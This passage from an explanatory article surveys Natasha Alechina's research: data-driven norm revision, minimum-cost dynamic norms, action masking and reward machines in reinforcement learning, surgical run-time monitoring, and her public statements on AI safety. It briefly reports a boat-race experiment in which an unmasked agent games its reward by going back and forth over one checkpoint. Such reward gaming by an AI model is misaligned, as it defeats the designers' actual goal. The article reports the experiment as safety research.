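A norm can also be easy to monitor and still fail to serve its purpose. A road authority may want lower emissions but can only set rules about things like speed and distance. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to revise norms using records of past behaviour, without knowing how the agents work inside. Someone first labels each recorded journey as good or bad for the system's objectives. An algorithm then looks for a norm that forbids the bad journeys and allows the good ones, by making the existing norm stricter, weaker or different. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) had shown that finding a perfect norm is NP-complete,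 so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The 2022 method instead looks for a norm that improves on the existing one, even if it isn't perfect.

They tested it on 100 simulations of a 10-kilometre stretch of motorway, each with a randomly generated norm and 1,500 vehicles. A quarter of the drivers ignored the norm. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's emissions never exceeded a set level. According to *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Abstract)*, the original norms classified 54 per cent of journeys correctly on average. Weakening them raised this only to 56 per cent, because most were already too lax. Strengthening them raised it to 75 per cent, and free alteration to 78 per cent. Across all the experiments, the average improvement was about 30 per cent on the data used for the revision but only 13 per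 cent on new journeys, so much of the gain came from fitting the particular records. The vehicles in the 100 simulations were driving under the old norms, so these scores do not show how drivers would react to the new ones.

*Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2022) constructs norms from a logical objective without regard to cost. The norms are dynamic, meaning that what they forbid can depend on what has happened so far, as with a traffic light that lets each road go in turn. The most recent of these papers, *Synthesising Minimum Cost Dynamic Norms* (Alechina, Logan and Perelli, 2025), assigns a cost to each prohibition. This cost can represent the expense of enforcing the prohibition or the loss to the agent. At a junction, for example, stopping an ambulance might cost 100 and stopping a car 1.

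They measured the cost of a norm both at its most expensive moment and as an average over an endless run. A short pandemic lockdown does badly on the first measure and well on the second. Keeping the most expensive moment below a limit makes the construction no harder than it was without costs, though it was already very hard in the worst case.

With average cost, there may be no best norm. Suppose the ambulance must be able to keep crossing the junction without a crash. A light that stops the car at every tenth step is enough if the ambulance waits for those moments, and it costs 0.1 per step on average. A light that stops the car at every hundredth step costs 0.01. Stopping the car less often always costs less, but if the light never stops the car, the ambulance can't keep crossing safely. For a restricted class of objectives, Alechina, Logan and Perelli proved that there is always a norm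 within any chosen margin of the lowest possible cost. Their norms make forbidden actions impossible, so nobody has to watch for violations. The three researchers leave norms that agents can break, with a penalty for doing so, to future work.

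## Safe learning and her public views on AI safety

The norms in the 2025 paper restrict agents whose possible moves the designer knows. A reinforcement learning agent has to find out what its actions do by trying them. A bad move does no harm in a simulation, but a car that learns on real roads can crash before it has learned to avoid crashing. Alechina (2023), in *Pure Past Action Masking*, a seminar talk at the Open University, described two ways logic can help. A designer can specify what the agent should achieve and generate its rewards from that specification. The designer can also specify what the agent must never do and block those actions before the agent tries them.

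### Keeping a learner away from a cliff

The masterclass slides by Alechina and Maathuis show a grid with a start, a goal and a cliff. Each step loses 1 point, falling off the cliff loses 100 and reaching the goal earns 100. If the start and the goal are at opposite ends of the bottom row, with nine cliff squares between them, the best route goes up one square, right ten and down one. It crosses 11 ordinary squares before the goal, so it scores 100 − 11 = 89.

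An ordinary learning agent discovers the cliff by falling off it. It may keep falling even after it has found the best route, because it still makes some random moves in case there is a better one. If one move in ten is in a random direction, chosen from the four possible, the agent will step off the edge on about one walk in five.

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the agent can choose them. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) gave each action its own formula, and the agent may try an action only when its formula is true. On the grid, the formula for "right" could be "there is no cliff to the right", and for "down" it could be "there is no cliff below". With these formulas the agent never falls, even on its first walk, and it can still learn the 89-point route.

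Masks that depend only on the present state were already common. The new formulas can also refer to the past, with operators such as ⊖ ("in the previous state") and S ("since"). Suppose a siren warns of strong winds, and the agent must not step onto a square at the cliff's edge if the siren is sounding or has sounded in the last two steps. The formula for "right" becomes:

> ¬cliff-right ∧ (edge-right → (¬siren ∧ ¬⊖siren ∧ ¬⊖⊖siren))

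The agent may sense only its own position, since the mask can have a separate sensor for the siren. An agent on the edge when the siren starts can still move up to safety.

The mask does not have to store the whole history, because whether a formula is true now depends only on the present facts and on which parts of the formula were true one step earlier. In this example, the mask has to store only whether the siren was sounding one step ago and two steps ago, so the memory it needs does not grow with the number of steps.

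### What the mask guarantees

Varricchione and colleagues proved that an agent with a mask can learn the best policy that obeys the formulas, and that it never breaks them during or after training. The proof assumes that at least one action is always available. The mask makes the learning problem moderately larger. For formulas with ten different parts, it adds ten true-or-false features, which multiply the number of states by at most 1,024.

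The main alternative is a shield, which other researchers introduced in 2018. The designer states a requirement for the whole system, and a program works out which actions could eventually lead to a violation. Alechina's example in the talk is a car heading towards a cliff. The shield should stop the car from continuing in the same direction, but let it brake or turn. Building a shield requires a model of the environment and, in the worst case, doubly exponential time. Given the same information, a mask can block exactly the same actions as any shield, but Alechina pointed out that the formulas the mask needs can be very large.

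Masks need less computation than shields partly because they leave more of the work to the designer. Suppose a 100-litre hot water tank must never be empty or full, and its valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. To build a shield, the designer only has to write down these requirements, but to build a mask, the designer has to work out that the valve may open only if the tank holds 93 litres or less. Up to 2 litres flow in each second, so three seconds can bring the level from 93 to 99.

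The guarantee also covers only what the designer has written. If the edge of the cliff sometimes crumbled, an agent that obeyed the formulas above could still fall. The designer would have to put the edge squares out of bounds, which would lower the best possible score to 87.

Varricchione and colleagues tested masks in two small grid worlds. In the first, a robot serves drinks and snacks to four party guests. It must not give alcohol to children or serve anyone a second drink or a second snack, but it cannot tell guests apart or remember whom it has served. The mask has this information and blocks the "serve" action when it would break a rule. They compared the mask with a "restraining bolt", which gives the agent extra rewards for following the rules. Over ten runs, the agent with the bolt broke the rules a median of 164.5 times. The masked agent could not break them, and it learned the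 task faster, probably because it had fewer actions to try.

The second test was a boat race that Jan Leike and others designed in 2017 to show how agents exploit badly chosen rewards. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching a checkpoint in the clockwise direction earns 3, so an agent can gain 1 point every two moves by going back and forth over the same checkpoint. The unmasked agent learned to do this and made no progress around the track. The masked agent could move west only if it had last visited the south or east checkpoint, with similar rules for the other directions. It learned to complete laps and reached the best possible performance.

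The boat race mask works because its designers already knew about the loophole and which way the boat should go, so it could not have protected them from a loophole they had missed. In both tests, the mask also had perfect information about the facts in its formulas, such as which guests were children. Varricchione and colleagues left incomplete information, multiple learning agents and continuous actions to future work.

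### Rewards that leave room to choose

A mask keeps an agent from doing harm but does not specify what it should achieve. A reward machine, an automaton that sets the agent's rewards, specifies this. Reward machines are difficult to write by hand, so researchers had generated them from plans. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) showed a problem with basing the machine on a single plan.

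In their example, based on the video game Minecraft, an agent has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. If the reward machine is based on the plan for an iron bridge, the agent has to look for iron even when it is standing next to grass and a toolshed. A maximally permissive reward machine combines all the plans, so the agent can learn which one is best from where it is.

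They proved that the best policy under such a machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine based on one plan. If the abstract description of the task includes every step that the quickest solution needs, the agent can learn that solution. If the description leaves out grass, for instance, the agent gets no credit for starting to build a rope bridge.

They tested the machines on three tasks, each on ten maps of 41 by 41 squares. The agents with the permissive machine earned the highest rewards on all three tasks but took longer to learn, especially when they could choose between finding gold and finding a gem. On one map for that task, the agent with the permissive machine finished in 60 steps by fetching the gem, while an agent whose machine required it to reach the gold by a rope bridge took 63. An agent that had to build an iron bridge had not learned to finish after 10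 million training steps. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions, so the method suits tasks with short abstract descriptions.

An ordinary reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot remember paths of arbitrary length. A rescue robot might need to do this, for example, to go back the way it came because that route is known to be safe. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to the reward machine, a memory in which the last item in is the first out. In the paper's maze task, each move on the way to a treasure puts a direction on the stack. On the way back, the agent must move opposite to the direction on top, which then comes off the stack.

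A path of 20 moves in four directions has about 1.1 trillion possible stacks, too many to learn about one by one, but the agent needs to see only the top item to know which way to go. Agents that saw only the top item learned to solve 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 mazes, while agents that saw the whole stack solved only the smallest. Varricchione and colleagues also give a way to check whether seeing the top few items is enough for a given task, though for long tasks the check requires solving a much larger problem first.

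The stack also helped in a task with continuous movement, where agents had to touch numbered balls and then repeat a pattern in reverse. On the larger of two maps, only the agent with the pushdown machine learned the task, while a neural network with built-in memory did not.

### Monitoring an operation

In robot-assisted surgery a human controls the robot, so the aim of monitoring is to warn the surgeon, not to block actions. *Run-time Monitoring for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (late 2024), by Gogoladze, Alechina and colleagues, lists what a warning system could monitor during the removal of a cancerous oesophagus. The list includes instruments that come too close to the aorta, touch each other or leave the camera's view. It also includes movements that are too fast or hesitant, pauses of more than a few seconds, stitches in the wrong direction and unfinished stages of the operation.

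Some of these properties are easy to write in temporal logic, such as "the distance to the aorta is always greater than d", but choosing d is difficult. A warning at zero distance comes too late, while a warning at 1 centimetre may interrupt a surgeon who needs to work closer than that. What counts as hesitant also differs between surgeons, so Gogoladze and colleagues plan to learn each surgeon's normal movements from recordings. Their first experiment used position and speed data from two stitches on a research robot.

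The following year they tried the idea in an operating theatre. For *Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input*, Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues first surveyed 32 surgeons, who rated the likely benefit of a warning system at 4.4 out of 5 on average. The most popular warning, chosen by 81 per cent, was for excessive force on tissue. The researchers could not monitor force because the manufacturer does not give outsiders access to the robot's sensors. Instead, they used the surgeon's video to check the simplest property, that all four instruments stay in view.

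The test lasted 15 minutes during a stomach cancer operation in Utrecht, and the surgeon received no warnings. A neural network identified the instruments in each frame, and a separate program checked the formula exactly against those results, so the warnings could be only as reliable as the network. Together they took at most 36 milliseconds per frame, just within the 40 available, and checking the formula took at most 6.1 of those. In a sample of 30 frames, the network was wrong in 14 of 120 judgements about whether an instrument was visible. In 11 of the 14 it detected an instrument that was not there, which can hide a real violation. The network had been trained on videos of a different operation, which may explain some of the mistakes.

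### What she has said in public

Alechina has presented her views on AI safety to wider audiences at least twice. The first was an online masterclass with Clara Maathuis on 24 June 2024. KIVI, the Dutch engineers' institute, announced it as part of International Women in Engineering Day (*Safe and Responsible AI*, 2024). The slides do not show who presented which part, so the statements on safe AI are best read as joint ones, although that part closely matches Alechina's research.

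Alechina and Maathuis define AI safety as "ensuring that AI system operates as intended and causes no unintended harm". Their examples of failure include an image classifier that mistook a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit after someone added "noise" to the sign, and a chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide. They ask whether language models can be made 100 per cent reliable, so that people could use them to fly planes or give medical advice and counselling. They answer "NO", because a language model is a summary of text with "no notion of real world and facts".

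This answer applies only to the model. The slides distinguish the model from the agent built around it, which can look up current information, call mathematical functions and intercept undesirable output. An unreliable model could therefore be part of a more reliable system.

The second occasion was her inaugural lecture that November. It followed a symposium on trustworthy AI, to which Open Universiteit (2024) had invited Virginia Dignum and Roberto Zicari as guest speakers. In a preview of the lecture in Computable (2024), she said the central problem is that we do not know what systems based on learning have learned. She gave this as a reason self-flying aircraft cannot yet replace human pilots. She also said that robot vehicles had an unacceptable accident rate, but the article gives no figures and does not name the vehicles, so the remark is hard to check against crash records.

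Alechina proposed combining machine learning with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. She argued that language models make things up because they cannot tell truth from falsehood, but that people can still verify their output. For example, a program could check whether an AI-generated treatment plan follows medical guidelines.

Both the slides on safe AI and the *Computable* article are about errors in particular systems. They do not discuss catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development, and it is unconfirmed whether Alechina has taken a public position on any of these.

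### How far verification can go

Mathematics offers strong support for generating first and verifying afterwards. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Readers can trust such a proof without knowing what the model has learned, as long as they trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means.

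A treatment plan is harder to check than a proof. Someone first has to turn the guidelines into precise rules, and a plan that follows every rule can still harm a patient whose records omit an allergy. For many other tasks, such as counselling, there may be no rules that define a good answer. In a Gresham College lecture, Jones (2026) argued that general-purpose systems like language models have no single ground truth to measure them against, so "we cannot tame them through verification alone". Jones recommends filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring behaviour and keeping humans involved in decisions. Alechina's masks and surgical monitor are forms of filtering and monitoring, so she and Jones disagree mostly about how much of a system's behaviour a formula can cover.

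Verifying the networks themselves is also difficult. According to the masterclass slides, this means checking whether every input in one set leads to an output in another. One example is checking that a network will still recognise a picture of a pig after any small change to the image. In June 2024, Alechina and Maathuis wrote that the available tools could handle "smallish" networks. Their example was TaxiNet, which has about 10,000 nodes and uses a camera on an aircraft's nosewheel to estimate how far the aircraft has strayed from its path on the ground. Verification showed that noisy images could make it report a large error when there was none. Large language models are vastly larger than TaxiNet. They have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Computable, although parameters are the adjustable values of the connections, not nodes.

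The slides propose building the constraints into the learning process instead of verifying a finished network, and describe this research as just beginning. In reinforcement learning, action masking already avoids the problem of size, because the mask works the same way however large the agent's network is. To use it for counselling, a designer would need a formula for when a reply is harmful and a reliable way to tell whether the person asking is at risk.
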